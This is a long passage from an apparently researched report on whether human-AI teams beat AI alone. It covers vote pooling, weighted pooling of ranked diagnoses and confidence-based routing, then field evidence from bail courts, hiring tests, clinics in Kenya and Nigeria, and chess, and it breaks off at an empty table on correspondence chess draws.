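In most of the experiments so far, a person saw the AI's answer before deciding, and often rejected good advice. People's own judgments may contain useful information that is lost when they have to weigh those judgments against the AI's. If so, a team should do better when a rule, instead of the person, combines the two. The rule can pool independent answers from people and AI systems, or route each case to one or the other.

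Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested this explanation with a simple form of pooling for yes-or-no questions. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer casts the deciding vote. The researchers took about 41,800 decisions from ten earlier datasets, covering subjects such as skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, fake hotel reviews and the risk of rearrest. They worked out how the vote would have gone for every possible pair of unaided people, and compared its accuracy with that of people who had seen the AI's advice. The vote was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

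Most of the difference came from cases on which the first person and the AI disagreed:

| | Share of all cases | Advised person ends up right | Second person's vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

Advised people mostly stuck to their first answer, which helped when the AI was wrong but hurt when it was right. In 1,000 cases, these rates imply that they would correct about 104 of the AI's errors and spoil about 139 of its correct answers. The vote would correct and spoil about 61 each. So taking away the last word removed the loss, but on average the team only matched the AI alone. This calculation is rough because it averages over very different tasks, but it fits Berger and colleagues' finding that the vote narrowed the gap where advised people did worse than the AI alone.

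The comparison also favours the vote a little, because the vote needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases and some of its advantage comes from that extra labour. When people see the AI's analysis can't fully explain poor teamwork, since doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues did about as well whether they saw GPT-4's analysis before or after answering.

### When a vote can beat the AI

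Under this procedure, two people have to agree before they can overrule the AI. Suppose each person is right with probability $h$, the AI is right with probability $a$, and their errors are unrelated. The vote corrects a share $(1-a)h^2$ of all cases and spoils a share $a(1-h)^2$, so it beats the AI when

$$\left(\frac{h}{1-h}\right)^2 > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

If the two people are each right 75% of the time, the left side is 9, and the vote beats any AI that is less than 90% accurate. When the AI is right in about 850 of 1,000 cases, the two people correct 84 of its errors and overturn 53 of its correct answers, so the vote gets 881 right. When the AI is right in about 950, they correct 28 errors and overturn 59 correct answers, so the vote gets 919 right, fewer than the AI alone.

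Real errors tend to fall on the same cases, which makes the limit stricter. In *Beyond AI advice*, the second person often shared the AI's mistake, presumably because those cases were hard for everyone. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier analysis by the same group, calculates that if people's errors closely follow one another's and the machine's, the vote does worse than a machine that is more accurate than the people.

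### Pooling ranked diagnoses

Pooling works better when a question has many possible answers, as a diagnosis usually does. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) pooled 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had entered in an app called Human Dx for 2,133 written cases. Most of the doctors were still in specialist training. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, each listed five possible diagnoses for the same cases.

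Pooling free-text diagnoses requires recognizing when two of them mean the same disease. The researchers' software standardized the wording and looked it up in SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary that gives each concept and all its synonyms one code. It found exact matches for 84% of the doctors' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, it used the concept closest in meaning.

Each diagnosis then earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The formula multiplied these points by a weight for whoever had written the list, then added them up. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases, giving more credit for being right when the others were wrong. Each model had its own weight, but all the doctors shared one because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases. The researchers tested the result on the remaining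 cases.

Here is an invented patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that can resemble both tuberculosis and lymphoma:

| | Weight | Tuberculosis | Lymphoma | Sarcoidosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 1.0 (first) | – | 0.5 (second) |
| Model B | 0.8 | – | 0.8 (first) | 0.4 (second) |
| *Total for the two models* | | *1.0* | *0.8* | *0.9* |
| Doctor | 0.6 | 0.3 (second) | – | 0.6 (first) |
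| *Total for all three* | | *1.3* | *0.8* | *1.5* |

The doctor's judgment has the lowest weight but still changes the answer, because both models ranked sarcoidosis second and disagreed about which disease came first. When many diseases are possible, diagnoses are more likely to agree if they are right than if they are wrong. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so people who get it wrong always agree.

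Four of Zöller's five models outperformed the average doctor, and all five pooled together outperformed 85% of doctors. Adding one doctor still improved the results of every model and of the pool, and adding more doctors improved them further.

However, one doctor could have supplied a missing diagnosis in only about 10% of cases. The model that missed the fewest diagnoses left the right one off its list in 34% of cases, and a typical doctor had it in about 30% of those. One doctor could probably have added less to the pool of five, because the models would already have supplied some of the diagnoses that others missed.

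These results may understate what doctors can contribute, because the doctors were allowed to enter just one diagnosis while the models had to give five, and people practising on a phone app may not try as hard as they would with a patient. But Zöller and colleagues warn that the cases may leave out many of the straightforward ones doctors see every day, so the gain in a clinic would probably be smaller.

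### Would another model do just as well?

A hospital could buy a second opinion from another AI company. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) found that pools of three models included the right diagnosis among their top five 75.3% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the average single model. That is a large gain without any doctors, but beating the average model is easier than beating the best one. Zöller's pool of five models included the right diagnosis in its top five more often than the best single model did, but ranked it first only about as often.

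Adding a person to a model still seems more useful than adding a second model, if the person and the models are about equally good. In Zöller's data, the models agreed with each other more than with doctors, especially when the models were wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found the same with newer models. The correlation between the errors of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. Someone who always knew which of two answers to choose would have been right 74.9% of the time when choosing between the two models, and 78% to 79% of the time when choosing between one model and a group of people.

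But these advantages depend on the model not being too far ahead of the human. Zöller and colleagues found that a doctor helped the worst model most and the best model least. Their models are also more than two years old, and a model that missed 10% of diagnoses instead of 34% would leave a doctor far less to add. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a study of predictions about new business ventures, found no gain from averaging the best human's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, or from any other pairing of a human and a model. The only pair that did slightly better than Gemini alone was Gemini with another model. This shows that adding a human's judgment to a model's doesn't always help, though predicting business success is too different from diagnosis to show that Zöller's result no longer holds.

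Stefan Herzog, one of Zöller's co-authors, drew a broader conclusion in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, saying that AI should complement humans, not replace them. The study supports asking doctors for their opinions, but it provides no evidence for letting one of them overrule the pooled result, because no doctor in it saw the pooled list.

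### Routing

Pooling needs human answers to many or all of the cases. Routing saves labour by asking people only about cases where they are likely to do better than the AI. Researchers usually choose these cases by the AI's confidence. They first check, on cases with known answers, how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. They then choose a threshold, accept the AI's answer above it, and use the human's answer below it.

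Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and is confident about 800. It gets 760 of those right, but only 100 of the other 200. People would get 600 of the 800 right and 120 of the 200. The AI alone scores 860 and people alone score 720, but sending the 200 doubtful questions to people gives 880. Now suppose the AI's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, and the 200 questions are no harder than the rest. The AI would get 172 of them right and people only 144, so sending them to people would reduce the total from 860 to 832.

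Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this on 1,886 questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The questions involved looking up facts, reading long stories, solving graduate-level science problems, or judging whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. About 420 people answered online. GPT-5-mini, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer. They left 300 questions out of the routing test because the AI got almost all of them right, and used 40% of the rest to set the thresholds.

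On the other 952 questions, the majority answer of three people was right 49.9% of the time and the AI was right 68.9% of the time. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. Even this small gain overstates the benefit of routing because it comes from the best of several rules, and the study was much too small to distinguish such a gain from luck.

A larger gain was possible, because people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions. Sending each question to whichever would answer it correctly would have scored about 78%. But the rules sent 93% to 99% of questions to the AI, and people received hardly any of the questions on which they could help.

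Routing by the AI's confidence failed to pick out the questions people would answer better, for two reasons. On the transcripts, the AI's confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Elsewhere it was a reasonable guide to the AI's own errors, but the questions that were hard for the AI were usually hard for people too. On 122 of the questions where the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues found that the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the majority of three people was right 35.2% of the time.

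Better-qualified people might have changed the result, since the participants were lay people who had little chance of answering some of the science questions correctly. But GPT-5-mini was far from the best model available, so testing experts with a leading model would raise the accuracy of both the people and the AI. Participants could also consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them entirely, which may have made their errors more like the AI's.

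The AI's 19-point lead was not the only reason for the failure. Shi and colleagues followed up with 3,957 questions chosen to be difficult for AI, on which people scored 62.5% and Sonnet 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so perfect routing would have reached 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of question set, model, human group and confidence measure. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. Routing by the content of the question found more of the cases where people could help than one of the confidence measures did, but it also discarded more of the AI's correct answers.

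Routing has worked in narrower settings. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an earlier study of fact-checking, AI alone was right 87.7% of the time and the majority of several people 80.6%. Xu and colleagues report that the routed combination scored 89.3%. On the cases that went to people, they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%, so people were more accurate where the AI was weak. Leibig's simulated referral of uncertain mammograms worked for the same reason, although there the radiologist was already better than the AI. The fact-checking study is one of the few clear cases of people improving the results of a stronger AI, in this case by 1.6 percentage points.

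Shi's experiment also supports part of the complaint about showing people the AI's answer. Some participants saw three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, before choosing their own. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong when tested alone, groups without this help were right 36.7% of the time and groups with it only 20.6%. The drop is large, but the way the experiment assigned people to these conditions doesn't prove that the help caused it. A system that combines human and AI answers should probably collect people's answers before they see the AI's.

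### A team that won with a human in charge

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on managing stock that had the opposite result. In a classroom, 69 participants ran a simulated shop, using sales data for three real fashion products, and decided how much to order in each period. Unsold stock cost money to keep, and running out meant losing sales. A standard formula recommended an order size, and a language model was given that recommendation, the product description and the calendar before making its own.

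The score is profit as a share of what the shop would have earned by meeting all demand with nothing left over:

| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person, after seeing both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

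When a person made the final decision, the team beat the better of the person and the model by about 10%, or five points on this scale, even though this arrangement was supposed to cause the trouble. When people only advised the model, the team did slightly worse than the model alone.

Three features of this task helped people override the model well. They made a series of connected decisions and saw the consequences of each one, while most participants in other experiments judge unrelated cases. They could also adjust the recommended order instead of only accepting or rejecting it. And the model was only slightly better than they were, so they didn't need to be very selective about when to override it.

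The model's mistakes were also easy to notice. For one product, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock in transit. The model sometimes failed to account for this and ordered too little. A person who saw the shelves stay empty could work out what had happened and order more. This is close to Meehl's broken leg, except that the model had the same information and failed to use it. People also reacted to sudden jumps in demand and to the seasons, ordering fewer blazers in summer and more as autumn approached.

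The result is statistically solid on average, but it covers only three products. Baek and colleagues also estimated, for each product, how much the average participant gained over the AI or their own unaided level, whichever was better. The gain was clearly positive for one product but could not be distinguished from zero for the other two. The "unaided" participants also had the formula's help, which makes them a tougher comparison than people with no help.

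Baek and colleagues also argue that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the product, did better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone. They can't observe this directly, because nobody played the same product both with and without the model, so they compare the spread of scores. If the model falls below some score, and so do 70% of people without its help but only 10% of people with it, then at least 60% must have benefited in this way. But the method uses the score at which the gap is widest, and with roughly 20 people in each group, some gap would usually appear by chance. The lower figures are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

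### Why better design mostly buys time

Baek and colleagues believe that people improved on the model with the same kind of reasoning the model used to improve on the formula. Both detected changes in demand, used knowledge of the seasons and detected missing orders. That explains why the team worked, but it also suggests the advantage may not last. The study tested fast, inexpensive models, and people would have one less thing to correct if a model reliably detected missing orders.

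Pooling has a similar limit. If people are again right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated to one another's or the AI's, the best formula would overrule an 80% accurate AI when two people both disagreed with it. Overruling a 99% accurate AI would take five. If five people reviewed 1,000 cases alongside that AI, they would unanimously reject about two of its ten errors, but also about one of its 990 correct answers. This is still complementarity, but it takes 5,000 human judgments to get about one more case right. Real people share some of their mistakes, so in practice it would take even more.

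A formula has one lasting advantage over a final human judge. As the AI improves, the formula can reduce the weight given to human judgments, eventually to zero, so that they don't make the result worse when they no longer help. This works only if someone keeps measuring the accuracy of both the people and the AI, because weights or thresholds learned with last year's model may be wrong for this year's.

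Better design can therefore still make a human-AI team more accurate than either alone when people and AI are close in ability and make different mistakes, as in Zöller's study. But when both work from the same information, better design mostly delays the point at which people stop being useful. That would change if the person knew something the AI could not find out, but Zöller's doctors and Xu's participants worked from the same written cases and questions as the models.

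## Field evidence from courts, hiring and clinics

Unlike people judging written cases, bail judges, hiring managers and clinicians often have more information than the software that advises them, and their decisions have real consequences that researchers can count. But those decisions also determine which outcomes can be observed. If a judge detains a defendant, for example, no one learns whether he would have returned to court.

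### Bail judges and risk scores

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared New York City judges with an algorithm that predicted how defendants would behave if released before trial. No data could show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, which means that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

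Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The algorithm takes the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour is on record, and picks the ten it rates riskiest to detain. If the remaining 80 commit fewer crimes than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge. The lenient judge had already picked ten people to detain, so this isn't quite a test of the algorithm alone.

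In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. But the judges had not seen its predictions, so the study compares the algorithm with judges working alone, not with human-AI teams.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges working with an algorithm in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges saw each defendant's risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain, which they could override for any reason. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

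A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them rearrested, however well she predicts. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those low-scoring defendants had been in jail, so no one knew how they would have behaved if released. But other judges had released nearly everyone with similar scores, so their records showed how the whole group tended to behave. Where no judge had released everyone in the group, the researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the line to a 100% release rate.

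By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) was on average 2.4 percentage points higher among the people they released than it would have been under the algorithm. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though that share has a standard error of 14 points.

These figures are shares of judges, not of overrides. Nobody knows how many individual overrides were right, because a detained defendant has no outcome to check. A judge who did worse than the algorithm overall may still have made some excellent overrides.

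The judges' choice of whom to detain looks poor even without comparing it with the algorithm's. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. For every 1,000 defendants, that is about 132 cases of misconduct under the judges' decisions and 147 if everyone were released. The 170 people detained would have added about 15 cases, a rate of 9%, so they were apparently safer to release than the people the judges let go. The margin of error is wide enough that they could have been somewhat riskier.

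The algorithm was very simple by today's standards. It added up points for factors such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. When Angelova and colleagues replaced it with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95%.

### What set the better judges apart

The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm the city used. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so this was not just luck. Experience, political party, a law degree and how often a judge overrode the algorithm did not predict which judges would outperform it. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

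To look for an explanation, the researchers divided the judges into two groups, one probably better and one probably worse. Compared with the algorithm at the same release rates, misconduct was 1.5 points lower in the better group and 3.5 points higher in the worse group. Both groups treated the facts in the algorithm's formula in much the same way, so Angelova and colleagues think the difference came from how judges used other information. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the worse judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

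The worse judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Meehl's broken-leg case assumes that a person can recognize a decisive fact, and most of these judges apparently couldn't.

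The better judges more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems, so their success may have come from preventing misconduct rather than predicting it. That would be a real benefit, but software could recommend the same conditions.

The judges' extra information was also not very private. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The report included a detailed description of the charges and sometimes an officer's warning about mental illness. The algorithm ignored these only because its formula did not include them, but a language model could read the whole report. The better judges therefore show that people can improve on a crude formula, which is weaker evidence that they could improve on a current model.

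Unlike participants in most laboratory experiments, judges can be blamed for their decisions. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges risk less blame for a lenient decision when the algorithm recommends it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but that misconduct changed little. So a judge may accept or reject a recommendation without having any view about whether it is accurate.

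### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hiring managers are more likely to have information that an algorithm lacks, because they interview the applicants. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that had introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red score. Managers saw the score but could hire anyone they liked.

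The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. This mattered because half of the workers whose jobs had ended left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. Introducing the test made new hires stay about 25% longer. This is augmentation, since the managers still made the decisions.

Hoffman and colleagues then studied what happened when managers went against the test, for example by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. They compared managers at the same location with similar applicant pools. Managers who made such exceptions at a rate one standard deviation above average hired people whose job tenures were 6–7% shorter.

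This does not prove that the exceptions caused the shorter stays. Nobody randomly assigned managers to follow the test, and the data include hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer, a manager who then hired a yellow one would wrongly seem to have overruled the test. The pattern still held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error was less likely.

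For a more direct check, they looked at applicants whom a manager passed over but who got a job at the same place a month or more later. They compared how long these applicants stayed with how long the lower-scoring people hired ahead of them stayed. If the manager had spotted something in the interview, the people hired first should have stayed longer. Instead, the green applicants who had to wait stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired before them. They also stayed 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired before them, but that difference was too uncertain to mean much.

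Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers who made more exceptions got more productive workers in exchange for shorter stays. They measured productivity by output per hour, which they had for about a quarter of the hires.

This study shows that managers who overruled the test more often got worse results, which is a good reason to limit overrides. But unlike the bail study, it doesn't estimate what would have happened if the test alone had chosen every worker, and some managers may still have known better than the test. The jobs were also simple and solitary, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's impressions may be worth more where the work is complex. The managers were recruiters who generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

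### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The bail and hiring algorithms are much older and simpler than language models. The field evidence on language models comes from clinics, and there is not much of it. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI. Nearly half of the studies used exam-style questions, and only 5% used data from real patients.

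*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi to work with or without an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most of the patients at these clinics. The assistant read the officer's notes during the visit and showed a green light for no concerns, yellow for minor ones or red for serious ones, along with advice that the officer could ignore.

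The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. It happened to 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the other group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Failure was slightly more common with AI in the raw figures but its odds were lower after adjustment, probably because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic accounted for 23% of patients in the AI group but only 9% in the other.

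The officers' notes did improve. Doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were both about 1.7 times as high with AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) had found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment across about 40,000 visits in an earlier study of nearly the same tool in the same network of clinics.

Ranji, a doctor, objected to the JAMA essay on the grounds that better scores on a measurable task need not mean healthier patients, and he cites the trial as an example. He says medicine learned this from decades of quality improvement, in which hospitals often adopted measures with little evidence that they helped patients. He thinks most studies in which AI outperforms doctors have the same weakness, because they score single steps such as choosing a test or following a guideline.

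Better notes don't necessarily mean healthier patients. The officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so part of the improvement may have been only in the notes. But the trial is weak evidence that the AI made no difference to health. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, and their results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Many common illnesses also get better whatever the clinician decides, so even a large gain in accuracy might prevent few failures. If better process scores aren't enough to show that AI alone gives good care, the same limit applies to doctors using AI.

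The trial's reviewing doctors also examined 1,000 of the AI's red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed 195 of the alerts completely, followed 573 in part and ignored 232.

The reviewers judged the officers' response clinically unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. At most 82 of those cases could have involved neutral or bad advice, so at least 634 involved good advice. Since the officers fully followed only 195 alerts, their usual mistake must have been failing to act fully on good advice rather than accepting bad advice. The sample contains only alerts, so it can't show how often the officers noticed serious problems the AI had missed.

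### When the reviewer has met the patient

In Kenya, the reviewers judged the quality of care from the officers' notes. If an officer failed to ask about a symptom, neither the AI nor the reviewer would know about it. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues avoided this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, by having a doctor also examine every patient (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026).

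A community health worker saw the patient first, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving a language model's comments. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient without seeing either version, and afterwards compared the two without being told which was which. For 59 of the patients, academic doctors who had never met them also rated the plans from the written records.

| | Plans with an error before AI | Change after AI |
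|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors, 59 patients | 63% | −15.8 points |
| Doctors who had examined the patient, same 59 patients | 93% | −3.6 points (not significant) |
| Doctors who had examined the patient, 450 patients | 64% | −0.9 points (not significant) |

The academic doctors saw a large improvement, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw almost none. The health workers agreed with the academics, saying after 95% of visits that the AI had helped them give better care. This disagreement is a serious problem for the many studies that test AI by having experts read written answers.

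The doctors who met the patients were not necessarily right, though. The disagreement was mainly over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more treatment. The academic doctors had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks, or the clinic doctors may have had good reasons to doubt that a particular patient would benefit.

Laboratory tests gave a more objective check, and they also showed little benefit. Before seeing the AI's comments, the health workers wanted to test 54% of patients for malaria, though only 2.6% had it. The AI brought this down to 50%, while the doctors tested 24% and missed very few cases. For urinary infections and anaemia, the AI led the health workers to order more tests, but these found almost no additional cases.

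The health workers also did not filter the AI's advice well. The AI made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the doctor's as towards it. The health workers followed around a third of all the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's.

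Replacing the health worker's judgment with the AI's would not have solved this, because much of the AI's advice was no better than the health worker's own plan. Poor history-taking was only part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the AI the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. These results therefore make a better case for a doctor's examination than most of the trials with written cases do.

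### Patients using a chatbot on their own

AI alone would have to get the facts from patients without a clinician's help. Bean and colleagues tested how well this works in the Oxford study (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) that Wachter cited against the JAMA essay. They gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

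Given the full scenario, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time. The gap was smaller for choosing where to seek help, which the chatbots got right 56.3% of the time and the participants less than 44.2%. People with a chatbot did no better than people without one on either question.

Participants often left out important details, so the chatbot received a less complete description than the one in the scenario. Chatbots also often mentioned a relevant condition that participants then left out of their answers.

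The lost details support Wachter's doubts about AI alone. Handler describes another study in which models performed worse when they had to ask follow-up questions. As Emanuel and Baker-Butler objected, the participants were describing someone else's illness, and a chatbot designed to take a medical history would ask more questions. Even so, a score on a written case can't be used to estimate how well AI alone would do with the public.

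Participants working with a chatbot did far worse than the AI alone did with the full facts. They made the final decisions and ignored good suggestions, which is a problem for teams. Doctors did the same in many of the trials, but they know much more medicine than these participants, so they should ignore good advice less often.

This also complicates the idea of medical care by AI alone, because a patient at home can always ignore the advice to go to hospital. Removing the doctor leaves the patient as the final human judge, and patients are usually less accurate than doctors. Strictly speaking, AI can act alone only where its answer takes effect directly, as when it clears a mammogram and no radiologist looks at it.

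### The trial that is still missing

Neither MASAI nor any of these clinical studies randomly assigned patients to be diagnosed either by AI alone or by a doctor using AI. A week after the JAMA essay appeared in August 2026, Ranji was still calling for real-world comparisons of this kind, which suggests no such trial was well known by then.

The study of 461 online urgent-care visits that Emanuel and Baker-Butler cited comes closest. Shahriar reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* that reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal or reasonable in 86% of cases and the doctors' final decisions in 79%. The two differed in 199 visits, and in 111 of those at least one was inadequate or potentially harmful. The doctor's decision was worse in 71 of the 111 and the AI's recommendation in 40.

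If the doctors read the AI's advice, and they may not have, this would mean that they made the decision worse more often than better. But the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the company that makes it sponsored the study and took part in the reviewing. The researchers also left out 133 visits in which the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation, and those are the visits where a doctor would be most likely to help. Every patient got the doctor's treatment, so nobody knows what would have happened if they had followed the AI's recommendations instead.

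A proper trial would have the same AI question and diagnose every patient, then randomly assign each diagnosis either to stand or to go to a doctor, who could examine the patient and change it. The trial would have to include patients the AI was unsure about, and the AI would have to diagnose them without help in the AI-alone group. If it could refer them to a doctor, the trial would be testing a way of dividing cases between AI and doctors instead of AI alone.

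Safety would make that difficult. Researchers could start with minor complaints and have a doctor watch the AI-alone group, stepping in only to prevent serious harm. They would have to score the diagnosis the AI gave before the doctor stepped in, or the doctor's corrections would count as the AI's successes.

The trial would also need a reference standard that does not depend on either group's notes. In light of Kano, that probably means giving both groups the same laboratory tests and follow-up, with reviewers who don't know who made each diagnosis. In the group with doctors, researchers would have to record the AI's answer before the doctor saw it, so they could count good and bad overrides.

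Measuring diagnosis this way would be feasible. If doctors using AI correctly diagnosed 85% of patients and the AI alone 88%, a trial with roughly 2,000 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing an effect on health would be much harder. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalization and death could take more than 100,000 patients.

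## Chess: do human-engine teams still beat engines?

In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, played a match of what he called "advanced chess" against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each man could consult a chess engine, a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. With them, he drew 3–3. The engines protected both players from miscalculating, which took away much of Kasparov's advantage.

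In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament was open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters took part, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers. Kasparov concluded in a 2010 essay that weak players with a machine and a good process could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine but a worse process.

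That is a lot to conclude from one tournament. The amateurs' three computers didn't also compete on their own, so the result can't show how much the process added. But it suggests that playing chess well and using engines well are different skills.

People in these teams chose the opening, compared what several engines recommended, and decided which lines to analyze further. Wolff Morrow, then ranked ninth among American correspondence players, described his method in Nastasio's *Talking modern correspondence chess* (2018). He sorted the possible moves by piece, played out the engine's suggestions to see where they led, and made the engine examine moves it had not considered. He did not always play the engine's top-rated move.

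### How good were the freestyle teams' moves?

Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) compared the moves of freestyle teams with those of engines playing without people. Regan used another engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. For each player's games in an event, he measured how often the player chose Stockfish's top move and how much worse the player's moves were, on average, than Stockfish's. The whole collection contained 4,374 performances of at least 100 moves each.

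Regan compared 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 with almost the same number by engines alone. If the two had been equally good, each would have taken about half of the top places. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching Stockfish's moves, but slightly less than half of the top places for low average error.

The second measure is probably the better one. A team that consults several engines often settles on a move that all of them rate highly, and a different engine is likely to rate it highly too. So the 85 places may partly reflect how conventional the teams' moves were.

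On the other hand, the engines with the lowest average errors came from matches with two hours for the first 40 moves. The freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds a move, so coming close to those engines was an achievement. Stockfish also analysed most moves for no more than about 20 seconds, and may have marked some deep ideas as mistakes. Regan argues that such a quick analysis can still be used to compare the general quality of play, even if it misjudges individual moves.

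His figures make it plausible that the teams were at least as good as the engines of the time. They don't show that human judgment was the reason, because a team with several engines might have done as well by using a fixed rule to choose among them.

The JAMA essay's date of 2017 for engines overtaking human-engine teams is best treated as approximate, because people in chess disagreed about it. Nastasio wrote in 2018 that the strongest player was still a person with an engine. Morrow told Nastasio that he wouldn't lose to AlphaZero, DeepMind's new chess program, if he could use an engine. Neither cited a match between a team and an engine alone, and Morrow didn't claim that he would win.

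### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

The longest record of people playing with engines comes from correspondence chess, where players send each other their moves and may think for days. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and according to its table for *World Championship 29 Final*, players had 50 days for every ten moves.

CCLA, the Correspondence Chess League of America, lists the draws in the first 32 world championship finals. In the first 15, the last of which began in 1996, the share of draws was always between 26% and 49%. Then it rose steeply:

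| World championship final | Played | Share of games drawn |
|---|---|---|
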